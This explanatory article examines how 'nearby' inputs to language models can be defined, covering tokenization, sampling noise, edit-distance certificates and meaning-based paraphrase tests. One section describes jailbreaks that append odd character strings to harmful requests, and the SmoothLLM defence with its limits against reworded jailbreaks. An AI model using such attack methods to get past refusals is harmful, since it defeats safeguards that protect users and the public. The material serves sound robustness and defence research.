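# What Counts as a Nearby Input for a Language Model

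## Why closeness between texts needs a definition

Nobody can test a large language model on every text it might receive, so most claims about its behaviour extend results from a few tested inputs to similar ones. A tester who gets a sound answer to a medical question, for example, expects another sound answer when the question is reworded. That expectation is reasonable, but it depends on what counts as similar, and text has no built-in measure of similarity. A computer can measure how much two photographs differ by comparing their pixels, and when the difference is tiny, everyone agrees that they show the same thing. Two questions, however, can differ by one word and need different answers, or share no words and need the same answer.

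### What a model reads and what it returns

Before a language model processes a user's text, a tokenizer cuts the characters into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model handles each token as a single symbol. The usual vocabulary is tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run. One mistyped letter can therefore change several tokens at once. For example, a tokenizer may have one or two tokens for "ibuprofen" but have to break "ibuprofn" into odd fragments.

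The latest message is only part of what the model reads. It usually follows a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deployed the model, which the user rarely sees) and the conversation so far, and the input is all of this as one sequence of tokens. Two people who type the same question into different apps have given different inputs, and an input can have neighbours that differ only in a part the user never typed.

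The model computes a probability distribution over responses to an input, one token at a time. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score z, and a formula called softmax makes each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where the temperature T is a setting. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. The first token's probability rises to 87 per cent at T = 0.5 and falls to 45 per cent at T = 2. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. At T = 1, more than a third of runs in this example therefore begin with a token other than the top-scoring one, and each later token depends on the earlier ones. This variation between runs on the same input is called sampling noise.

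Setting the temperature to zero makes the system always take the top token, but the output can still vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to server traffic. A server handles users' requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order gives different last digits, and those digits decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the effect as big enough to invalidate a benchmark evaluation that ignores it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the effect is worst in models that write out long reasoning, because a rounding difference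 in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

One answer to question A and a different answer to question B prove very little. We need to compare the distributions of answers to each question, and estimating those takes several runs per question. *FormInv* (2026), a test of whether models' answers about theorems survive paraphrase, measured the variation on each unaltered prompt at temperature zero, found almost none, and therefore attributed the differences between paraphrases to wording. Most of its models were limited to 20 tokens or fewer per answer, which leaves little room for runs to differ, so tests with essay-length answers need this check more.

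### A test that came from images

The practice of testing a model on slightly altered copies of a known case comes from image recognition. A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers, so a change to the picture is also a list of numbers, whose size mathematicians call a norm. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network put a picture in a wrong category of their choosing. They measured size by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For every network and sample they studied, they found a barely visible change that caused the error, and one network labelled a whole series of altered pictures "ostrich".

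When a small change to a picture changes a classifier's answer, that counts as a fault only if such a change cannot alter what the picture shows. Szegedy and colleagues state this premise explicitly, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give a reason for it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to light. If no pixel changes by more than that, the camera would have recorded the same picture, so there is no reason for a classifier to label the two differently.

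This led to the standard local test, which requires a model to give the same label to every input in a ball of some radius around a picture. The ball is the test's neighbourhood, the set of inputs that count as close to the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues' reason for expecting the same label applies only to very small balls. Later work on handwritten digits used radii up to 0.4 of the pixel range, about a hundred times the camera's threshold, and at that size the premise that all inputs in the ball should share a label needs some other support.

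Text has no equivalent of the 1/255. Its smallest change is one character, which a reader can see, and deleting one negation word changes the sentiment of a sentence, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out. Researchers who applied the local test to text had to choose a substitute for the norm. *PerturbScore* (2023) lists edit distance, shift in meaning and change of grammar among the candidates, and says an accurate measure is hard to find because the standard is partly subjective.

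One popular approach was to draw the ball around a word's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the word, since distances between such lists can be measured. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that almost every point in such a ball corresponds to no word, so a model can fail the test at a point that no text could reach. They add that "good" and "bad" often lie close together in these spaces. Swapping words one for one also doesn't turn "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller", though the two give much the same verdict.

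### One question and five variants

Someone might ask a language model, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" A sound answer is cautious, because ibuprofen can weaken several blood-pressure drugs and the person should check with a pharmacist or doctor first. We can compare this question with five other messages.

- A typo: "Can I take ibuprofn with my blood-pressure tablets?"
- One word replaced: "Can I take ibuprofen without my blood-pressure tablets?"
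- A full rewording: "Is it safe to use Advil while on antihypertensives?" (Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, and antihypertensives are blood-pressure drugs.)
- A negative question: "Can't I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?"
- A preface: "I'm a pharmacist checking a leaflet. Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?"

Which of these is nearest to the original depends on what "near" means. The table ranks them from 1 (nearest) to 5 (farthest) under four definitions, with an equals sign for ties.

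| Variant | Few edits | Same meaning | Close in vector space | Same request in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ibuprofn" | 1 | 1= | 3 | 1 |
| "Can't I …?" | 2 | 1= | 1 | 3 |
| "without" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4= |
| Pharmacist's preface | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4= |
| "Advil … antihypertensives" | 5 | 1= | 4 | 2 |

The first column ranks the texts by the number of changed words, then by changed characters to break ties. The typo drops one character, "Can't" adds two and "without" adds three; the preface adds six words, and the Advil version replaces every word. The second column is based on whether the two texts ask the same literal question. The last is based on what the sender is doing and why. "Can't I" suggests that somebody has already told the asker no, and the pharmacist is checking a text, not asking about tablets in the bathroom cabinet. The vector column is the least certain. Its order is plausible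 for an embedding of whole sentences, but it rests on a guess that a misspelt drug name changes the vector more than a small word like "without" does, and another embedding could well give a different order.

Even if some ranks are disputed, the order of the "without" variant and the Advil variant depends on the measure. The "without" variant is closer than the Advil variant by edits and probably by vectors, but it is the farthest of all five by meaning. The asker now wants to know about leaving out the blood-pressure tablets, and the answer should first tell them not to stop taking the tablets without medical advice.

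### Too sensitive and too invariant

How close a variant is to the original does not determine whether it should get the same answer. To separate the two questions, researchers imagine an oracle, an idealised judge that knows the right response to any input in a task. Compared with the oracle, a model can go wrong near a known case in two ways. It shows excess sensitivity if its response changes when the right response does not, and excess invariance if its response stays the same when the right response changes. A model that answers the original question correctly but fails to recognise "ibuprofn" shows excess sensitivity. If it gives the "without" question the same answer as the original, it shows excess invariance.

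The pairing comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). Most earlier research had looked only for excess sensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues instead built pictures with quite different contents for which an image network gave exactly the same probabilities across all 1,000 of its categories. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) consider the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every picture. It is useless, yet it passes every stability test because no small change can alter its output. The chatbot equivalent is a model that answers every health question with "Please ask your doctor," which would be perfectly stable on the five variants above.

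Language models have shown both errors. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for excess sensitivity, using physicians as a stand-in for the oracle. The researchers rewrote descriptions of patients by changing or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone more colourful or more anxious. They then asked physicians and five models whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral. Some rewrites might have changed the case itself, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, but by only 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, a medical model. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the sizes of the effects are dated. The design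 is still useful because it tests whether a model's answers change when those of competent people do not.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found the opposite error, in which models ignore a change that matters. They gave six models of that year 50 well-known programming exercises and altered the wording step by step. When they swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", only 54 per cent of the resulting programs stopped passing the tests for the original task. That figure probably overstates how often the models followed the change, since a program that fails the old tests may simply be broken. Deleting text had almost no effect if the function's name was left in place, with programs still passing in 85 per cent of cases. (The paper says 90 per cent of the prompt was deleted, but removing a tenth of the remaining tokens ten times would leave about a third.)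 Hiding the name cut pass rates by 10 to 21 percentage points. The name also makes the result for swapped words harder to interpret, because if the description asks for the minimum and the function's name still refers to the maximum, it is not obvious which program is correct.

That difficulty is general. The oracle returns one label for a picture of a digit, but for an open question it can only give a range of acceptable replies, and the limits of that range are debatable. The pharmacist needs the same facts as the patient, but a good reply to the pharmacist would probably name the classes of drug and skip the advice to see a pharmacist. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) counts under-use of information about the user as a harm in itself, because it makes answers too general. By that standard, a model that treats the pharmacist exactly like the patient has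 missed a relevant difference rather than passed a stability test.

Human judgements used in place of a definition also vary. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians, whose judgement defines the right answer, changed their treatment recommendations more often than the models did when the same case was presented as a summary or a conversation. Either some of the format changes mattered clinically or the clinicians were too sensitive to them, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

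### Why no radius works for a distance that disagrees with the oracle

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show why choosing the size of the neighbourhood carefully is not enough to avoid both errors. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any input, every other input with the same right response is closer than every input with a different one. Otherwise, the distance is misaligned.

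Suppose the distance measure is misaligned with the right responses around some input x. This means that some input x₁ has the same right response as x but lies farther away than x₂, the closest input with a different right response. A test that requires the same response to every input within some radius of x then fails whatever the radius. If the radius stops short of x₂, it also excludes x₁, so a model can pass while being too sensitive to handle x₁ correctly. If the radius includes x₂, the test requires x₂ to get the same response as x. A model can then pass only by answering x₂ wrongly, so the test rewards excess invariance.

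The ibuprofen variants show how hard it is to choose a suitable distance and radius. Suppose distance is the number of characters changed. Of the five variants, the nearest that clearly needs a different answer is "without", at three characters. A radius of two includes the typo and "Can't I", but the Advil version is dozens of characters away and goes untested. Any radius wide enough to include Advil also includes "without", and then the model with the best score is one that does not distinguish taking the tablets from leaving them out. Counting words is worse, because the typo and "without" are each one word away and no radius separates them. A measure of literal meaning avoids both problems but can still be wrong. If a good reply to "Can't I …?" has to address what the asker has already heard, the measure should not place that question as close as the typo.

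Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the original task. With such a distance and one correctly labeled example of each kind, one could label any new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. The proof covers classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so it is only an analogy for free-form answers. It also assumes alignment everywhere, whereas a tester needs it only for one task and around the inputs at hand. The proof leaves open whether a distance could meet that narrower need, perhaps by having people check each variant.

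The trade-off also occurs in practice. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model for reading handwritten digits that came with a certificate, meaning a proof that its output could not change for any input within a stated distance. The certificate covered 87 per cent of test images for changes of up to 0.4 in any pixel. One of the researchers then edited 50 images by hand, staying inside that limit, until each looked like a different digit. For 88 per cent of these, at least 70 per cent of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with the judges on 12 per cent. The proof was correct, but the certified distance was large enough to include images of other digits. Models trained to withstand larger changes did worse on such images, and every robust model tested did worse than an undefended one.

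These were small pictures of digits, and the researchers chose them because no other image task had models robust enough to show the effect clearly. The experiment did not measure how large the trade-off is for a language model. The argument still applies to text, because it requires only that the distance and the oracle disagree, and every simple distance between texts disagrees with the oracle on some pairs.

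Several common practices therefore depend on a choice of neighbourhood, even when nobody states it. Consistency tests lower a model's score for answering reworded questions differently, which is a fault only when the rewordings call for the same answer. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have reversed a decision, but "small" is undefined until somebody picks a measure. Safety testers reword harmful requests to see whether the model still refuses, and they have to decide whether a preface like the pharmacist's disguises the request or really changes it. Developers train models to respond alike to pairs of inputs, and if a "with" and "without" pair slips in, the model learns to ignore the word that matters. Auditors draw conclusions about prompts they never ran because those prompts resemble ones they did run.

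## Nearness as a small number of edits

The most literal definition of a nearby text counts the edits needed to turn one text into another. Two programs will always get the same count, and nobody has to judge whether the texts mean the same thing, which people may disagree about. Small counts also cover many accidental changes, such as dropped letters and stray spaces, and even formatting changes of this size can swing a model's benchmark scores. The biggest advantage of edit counts is that they allow proofs, because the texts within two edits of a question form an exact set and a proof can cover all of them without anyone running the model on each one.

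### Hamming and Levenshtein distance

Hamming distance compares two strings of equal length, position by position, and counts the positions where the symbols differ. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, use it to analyse a defence for chatbots. Levenshtein distance, which is what people usually mean by "edit distance", is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Either distance can count characters or words. These are the values for two variants of the ibuprofen question:

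| Change | Levenshtein, characters | Levenshtein, words | Hamming, characters | Hamming, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ibuprofen" to "ibuprofn" | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| "with" to "without" | 3 | 1 | undefined | 1 |

Character-level Hamming distance is undefined here because both changes alter the length of the text. Adding a blank at the end of the shorter text doesn't help much. The missing "e" shifts everything after it one place to the left, so the padded text with the typo differs from the original in 32 positions.

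Levenshtein distance avoids that problem, but it counts swapping two neighbouring letters, a common typing error, as two edits. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), which proves guarantees for text classifiers, lets the tester choose which operations count. The distance can then depend on direction. If the tester allows only deletions, one edit turns "ibuprofen" into "ibuprofn", but no number of edits turns "ibuprofn" back into "ibuprofen".

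### One text, many token sequences

Edits can also be counted in tokens, the units a language model takes as input, rather than in characters or words. A tokenizer normally splits a given text the same way every time, but its vocabulary permits many other splits. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" with a space before it, which can be a single token, a space followed by "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. All the splits of a text are at distance zero from each other when measured in characters, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens for each.

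Zheng and colleagues tested whether splitting the same text into different tokens affects a model's scores. They gave three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the questions from 20 English benchmarks, once with the usual tokens, once with a random finer split and once with each character as its own token. The models had seen only the usual splits in training. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

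| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored best with normal tokens also lost the least when the text was split in unusual ways. In a few tasks, an unusual split helped. The Llama tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. When the researchers grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent.

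Zheng and colleagues' explanation makes the experiment relevant to typing errors. Llama correctly repeated about nine in ten oddly split words. But when shown a real misspelling next to a correctly spelt word in an unusual split, it identified the misspelling only 56 per cent of the time, close to guessing. The model apparently recognises the word but treats the odd split as a typo. Base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, recognise the words equally well but continue in the same apparent style, with garbled spelling, while chat models answer normally. This gives some reason to expect that a chat model would also cope with "ibuprofn", although the evidence is indirect, since a real typo also removes a letter.

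The result is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test on 27 languages and six tasks. Random splits lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 23.8 per cent, Qwen3-8B by 11.4 per cent and Gemma-3-12B by 9.9 per cent. With one token per character, the losses were 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 per cent. The same Llama model lost about half as much from random splits in the English tests, though the tasks differ. Scores fell more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

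A finer split makes the input longer, which could by itself explain the drop in performance. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated one task with splits that kept the input within 5 per cent of its normal length. Most of the drop remained, so the position of the cuts evidently matters too. Zheng and colleagues found short-answer tasks more robust than multiple choice, while Ghosh and Jyothi found the reverse. Ghosh and Jyothi used only two short-answer tasks, one of them school mathematics, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the answer format.

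A guarantee about "two edits" means little unless it specifies the unit, such as characters or tokens. A guarantee for two changed tokens may not cover one dropped letter, because dropping a letter can split one token into three or four. If the guarantee covers only substitutions, it doesn't cover a typo that changes the number of tokens.

### Proving that a vote cannot change

If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token question has about 475 billion neighbours that differ from it in one or two tokens. Nobody can run them all, and running only known attacks leaves the rest untested. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) notes that new attacks keep defeating defences that had withstood the old ones. Levine and Feizi wanted a certificate that would also hold against future attacks.

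The method was for images, but it works the same way with tokens in place of pixels. The system makes many copies of the input and hides all but a few randomly chosen tokens in each, a step called ablation. The model then labels each copy, for example as "refuse" or "comply", and the system returns the most common label.

Take a question of 20 tokens, with 5 left visible in each copy, and suppose somebody changes 2 of the 20. There are C(20,5) = 15,504 ways to choose which 5 tokens stay visible, and C(18,5) = 8,568 of these avoid both changed tokens. A random copy therefore misses both changes with probability

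C(18,5) / C(20,5) = 8,568 / 15,504 ≈ 0.55.

When a copy contains neither changed token, it is the same for the original question and the altered one, so the model gives both the same label. The remaining 45 per cent of copies contain at least one changed token, and the proof assumes the worst case, in which every vote for the winning label among them switches. The winner can then lose at most 44.7 percentage points. If it started with more than 94.7 per cent of the vote, it still has more than half, and no choice of two replacement tokens can change the result. This holds regardless of how the model works.

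The same calculation gives the share of votes the winner needs in other cases with 20 tokens.

| Tokens left visible | 1 token changed | 2 tokens changed | 3 tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0% | 69.5% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 94.7% | impossible |
| 10 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Hiding more tokens makes the certificate easier to obtain but gives the model less to read. With two visible tokens, it might have to label the ibuprofen question from only "take" and "my". With ten, a single changed token appears in half the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee that the label would survive the change. Levine and Feizi found the same trade-off with handwritten digits. When they kept 5 of 784 pixels, the system classified about 32 per cent of digits correctly. With 45 pixels, it classified about 97 per cent correctly, and the median certificate covered changes to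 8 pixels.

These certificates apply to the voting system, not to an ordinary single run of the model. They also hold only with a stated confidence, such as 95 per cent, because the system estimates the vote from a sample of copies. If 950 of 1,000 copies choose the winner, the true share could easily be below 94.7 per cent, so the certificate for two changes fails. Somebody also has to sort free-form answers into categories before the system can count the votes.

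### How far the certificates reach

Certificates of this kind have been small for language models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, with 1,000 altered copies of each text. With word masking alone, the average certificate covered 1.24 changed words for sentences from film reviews, 2.78 for news items and 0.80 for mathematical word problems. The paper's own method, which fills the gaps with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning has drifted, raised these averages to 1.58, 3.51 and 1.16 words.

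The certificate behind these figures counts changes to a text after a language model has shortened it to its most important words. It doesn't cover edits to the full text that change which words are kept. The proof also requires two copies to be identical whenever all the changed words are hidden. Replacing a hidden word with one of its synonyms weakens the proof, because the copy still depends on the hidden word. The figures for plain masking are lower but don't have this problem with synonyms.

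Masking handles only substitutions, because an inserted or missing token shifts all the positions after it. *RS-Del* (2023) also covers insertions and deletions by deleting each token from the copies with the same probability p. With probability p^r, the deletions remove all the tokens affected by r edits, which makes the copies of the original and edited texts identical. The winning label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. If p is 0.9 and the winner has 95 per cent of the vote, five edits leave it with at least 54 per cent. Six could reduce it to 48 per cent, so the certificate covers at most five edits.

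This certificate is better than the one masking gave for the 20-token question with five visible tokens, but each copy now keeps only a tenth of its tokens. A 20-token question would shrink to two tokens on average, while a 500-token e-mail would still have about fifty. *CERT-ED* (2024) applied the method to ordinary text and trained the classifier on texts with missing tokens so that it could handle them. Huang and colleagues then raised the deletion rate for longer texts. On film reviews, reviews of local businesses, spam and unreliable news, this increased the average certified distance by more than 50 per cent over earlier methods. The classifier was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and the results do not show how a modern chatbot would do.

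A chatbot's input also includes the system prompt, and hiding parts of that would disrupt the application. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, therefore keep the system prompt whole and hide tokens only in the user's message. They leave the hidden tokens in place and stop the model from attending to them, so the visible ones keep their positions. The neighbourhood contains altered messages under one fixed system prompt, so a certificate for it does not cover the same message in another app. The paper also reports large certificates for copies that keep half or more of the message, but its own proof rules these out because, as explained above, one changed token would already appear in at least half the copies.

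### A defence that relies on fragile attacks

Robey and colleagues used voting to defend against jailbreaks that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. They found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in these strings could cut the success rate to below 1 per cent. Their defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the whole prompt and alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a classifier labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

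An ablation certificate requires the model to respond alike to neighbouring texts, whereas SmoothLLM works because the model responds differently to the neighbours of an attack. The model should refuse the harmful request with or without the odd characters, so the attack exploits excess sensitivity to small edits, and SmoothLLM uses the same sensitivity to defeat the attack.

Its guarantee assumes that the attack is what Robey and colleagues call *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails if at least k characters of the added string differ from the original and succeeds otherwise. Given k, the lengths of the request and the added string, and the percentage of characters altered, one can calculate the chance that a single copy defeats the attack. The binomial formula for repeated coin tosses then gives the chance that at least half the copies do so. Unlike the ablation proof, which holds for any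 model, this one holds only for k-unstable attacks.

Without a defence, attacks of this type succeeded in 98 per cent of cases on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. SmoothLLM reduced the rate to below 1 per cent for both when it used more than six copies and random character replacements. It was less effective against jailbreaks that reword the request in ordinary language, and only halved the success rate of one such method on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence also worsens answers for ordinary users. With 5 per cent of each prompt altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent.

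Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the assumption on the same two models and found that it fails. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate declined gradually and did not drop to zero at any particular k. For one type of alteration on Llama 2, the curve that fitted the data was

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3 per cent. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, called (k, ε)-unstable. Once at least k characters of the added string have changed, the attack may still succeed, but with probability no greater than ε.

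In the worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05, and the curve drops below that level at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and each copy changes 24 characters at random. About 98 per cent of copies have six or more changes in the attack string, and at least 95 per cent of those defeat the attack, so a single copy defeats it about 93 per cent of the time. With ten copies, the attack succeeds only if it survives in six or more, which happens about once in 50,000 tries.

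That last figure is too optimistic to rely on, because the curve is an average over many attacks and the calculation applies that average to each one. If 5 per cent of attack strings survive nearly any alteration and the other 95 per cent survive none, the average is still 5 per cent, but extra copies don't help against the durable strings, which survive in nearly every copy and so determine the vote. Applying the certificate to a particular attack would require measuring ε for that attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies, and they acknowledge that their results come only from models with 7 billion parameters.

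### When one edit reverses the meaning

As the ibuprofen variants showed, the main objection to edit distance is that reversing a sentence's meaning can take far fewer edits than paraphrasing it faithfully. "I am not allergic to ibuprofen" and "I am now allergic to ibuprofen" differ by a single letter. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling edit distance "still a syntactic surrogate" for the meaning-preserving attacks they want to measure. The same problem arises when researchers use edit distance to find the smallest change that explains a decision.

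Defenders of certificates can reply that a narrow guarantee still holds within its range. A proof about two changed words covers billions of texts, far more than anyone could test, including edits that no attacker has tried yet. It doesn't cover paraphrases, but a tester can check those by other means. This reply answers half of the objection well, since leaving out paraphrases makes the guarantee incomplete but not wrong.

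Reversals inside the neighbourhood are more serious because they can make the guarantee harmful, as with the certified digit reader. If a system had a one-word certificate for its answer to "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?", it would provably give the same answer if "with" were changed to "without". One could try to certify only harmless edits, such as misspellings that don't form another word, but the ablation proof can't make that exception because it uses only the number of changed tokens.

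Whether this matters depends on the labels. A filter that only sorts messages by topic should put the "with" and "without" questions in the same category, so a one-word certificate for it would be useful. Certificates also suit long texts with broad labels, because changing two words in a 500-word e-mail will rarely turn spam into legitimate mail. In mathematical word problems, by contrast, changing one number usually changes the right answer, so a system with a one-word certificate would have to give the old answer to the new problem. A system that read every number correctly would often have a certificate of zero, yet Wang and colleagues treat their rise from 0.80 to 1.16 certified words on such problems as an improvement.

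## Nearness as sameness of meaning

On this view, two inputs are near each other when they mean the same thing, however many edits separate them. A model should therefore give the same answer to every wording of a question. People who ask about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, for example, care about the medicines rather than how the question is phrased. If the meaning changes, as when "with" becomes "without", the answer should change to fit.

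Inputs with the same meaning also help to explain a model's errors. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) compares a language model with a child who gets a word problem about 7 + 7 wrong. The child may have misread the story or may be unable to add. Rewording the problem helps to tell which, but only if the sum stays the same, so the tester needs a way to check that it does.

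### Three tests for the same meaning

One test is to ask people whether a rewording preserves the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) recommend having people answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and accepting a rewording only if it averages at least 4. They advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call texts similar when only a few words differ. The "with" and "without" questions could easily get a high score for similarity.

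Bidirectional entailment replaces the rating with a narrower test of whether each text follows from the other. *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases* (Liu and Soh, 2022) derives this test from the definition of a paraphrase, since two sentences with the same meaning must entail each other. Researchers usually run the test with a small model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) counts two answers as equivalent only if the label is "entailment" in both directions. It first attaches the question to each answer, because "yes" or "Paris" alone entails very little.

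A question is neither true nor false, but we can compare the statements that a "yes" would affirm. Read strictly, the five variants come out like this:

| Variant | Follows from the original? | Original follows from it? | Passes both ways? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ibuprofn" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Can't I …?" | yes | yes | yes |
| Pharmacist's preface | no | yes | no |
| "without" | no | no | no |
| "Advil … antihypertensives" | no | no | no |

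The preface fails the test because it adds a fact about the sender. The "Can't I …?" wording still passes, since the test doesn't cover tone or what the phrasing implies about the asker.

*BALAR* (2026) uses a looser rule, under which a pair also passes if one direction is entailment and the other is neutral, on the grounds that such a partial match is often a correct answer with minor details missing. The pharmacist's preface passes under this rule.

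The third test is to instruct a large language model to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing. The rubric in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) requires that each question entail the other, that the new one add nothing irrelevant and omit nothing important, and that both have the same correct answer. Other prompts include worked examples. The prompt in *FactCorrector* (2026) gives "She bought a red car yesterday" and "She bought a car yesterday" as a pair to reject, although the looser entailment rule would accept them.

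### Does "Advil" pass for "ibuprofen"?

The Advil version fails the strict test in both directions, although most readers would call it the same question. Advil is a low-dose product sold without prescription, and ibuprofen also comes in stronger prescription tablets, so what is safe for Advil need not be safe for ibuprofen in general. In the other direction, "antihypertensives" covers a class of drugs, and "my blood-pressure tablets" may be only one of them. An entailment model would probably apply a looser test, because the people who label its training data go by what a reader would normally infer.

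Whether the difference matters depends on the question. Here the right answer is the same caution for either name, so the Advil version should pass. If the question were "How many can I take a day?", the tablet's strength would matter and the swap should fail. Some products sold under the Advil name also contain a decongestant that can raise blood pressure, which would matter for either question.

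Srikanth and colleagues make this dependence on the task explicit in their definition of a label-preserving paraphrase. A rewording qualifies if it keeps the right answer the same, doesn't contradict the context, and still fits the situation. In one of their problems, a man stands at a shop's checkout and the model has to say whether a new fact makes it more likely that he is smiling. "The man got a discount" can become "The man saved 10% with a coupon", which adds a percentage and a coupon but affects the answer in the same way.

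Models do not always treat a drug's brand and generic names alike. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped brand and generic names in two sets of medical exam questions, using a list annotated by physicians. Scores fell by 1 to 10 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included some of the original questions, and that the familiar wording had raised the original scores.

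Another possible reason is that a generic name often contains a clue to what the drug does. "Ibuprofen" shares its ending with ketoprofen, a related painkiller, whereas "Advil" has no such clue. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports tests of Olmo 3, an open model. For 12 to 18 per cent of the drugs tested, the model seemed to work out the class from a part of the name such as "-pril" or "-olol", and for more than half it showed little sign of having learned anything about the particular drug. Swapping one name for another can therefore make a question harder for a model without changing its meaning, and a test based on meaning should find this kind of weakness.

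### What people made of the older word swaps

Between about 2018 and 2022, many robustness tests replaced words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changed its answer. Researchers counted each changed answer as a fault in the classifier because they assumed the text still meant the same thing. When researchers asked people whether it did, they often said the meaning had changed.

Morris and colleagues checked two of these methods, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on reviews. Judges gave the altered texts average scores of 3.28 and 2.70 for preserving meaning, well below the threshold of 4. In one example, TextFooler turned a film that delivers "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one that delivers "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". It is reasonable for a classifier to change its label from positive to negative here, because the meaning has changed.

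The researchers then made TextFooler use only much closer synonyms and added a grammar check. Ratings rose to about 4. The attack's success rate against BERT, a 2018 language model, fell from 85 to 14 per cent on one set of film reviews and from 93 to 5 per cent on reviews of local businesses. Some of that fall occurred because stricter rules leave the search fewer texts to try, but most of the reported fragility depended on texts that people did not accept as having the same meaning.

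Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger check with 378 participants, nine methods and more than 3,000 texts. Participants gave 28 per cent of the altered reviews a different label from the original's, but they also mislabelled 11 per cent of the unaltered reviews, so the swaps probably account for about 17 percentage points. The share of altered texts that kept their label was only 55 per cent for two of the methods, barely better than chance, and 88 per cent for the best method, about the same as for unaltered reviews. When participants compared the altered text with the original, the average score for preserving meaning was 2.11 out of 4, where 2 stood for "somehow" and 3 for "almost".

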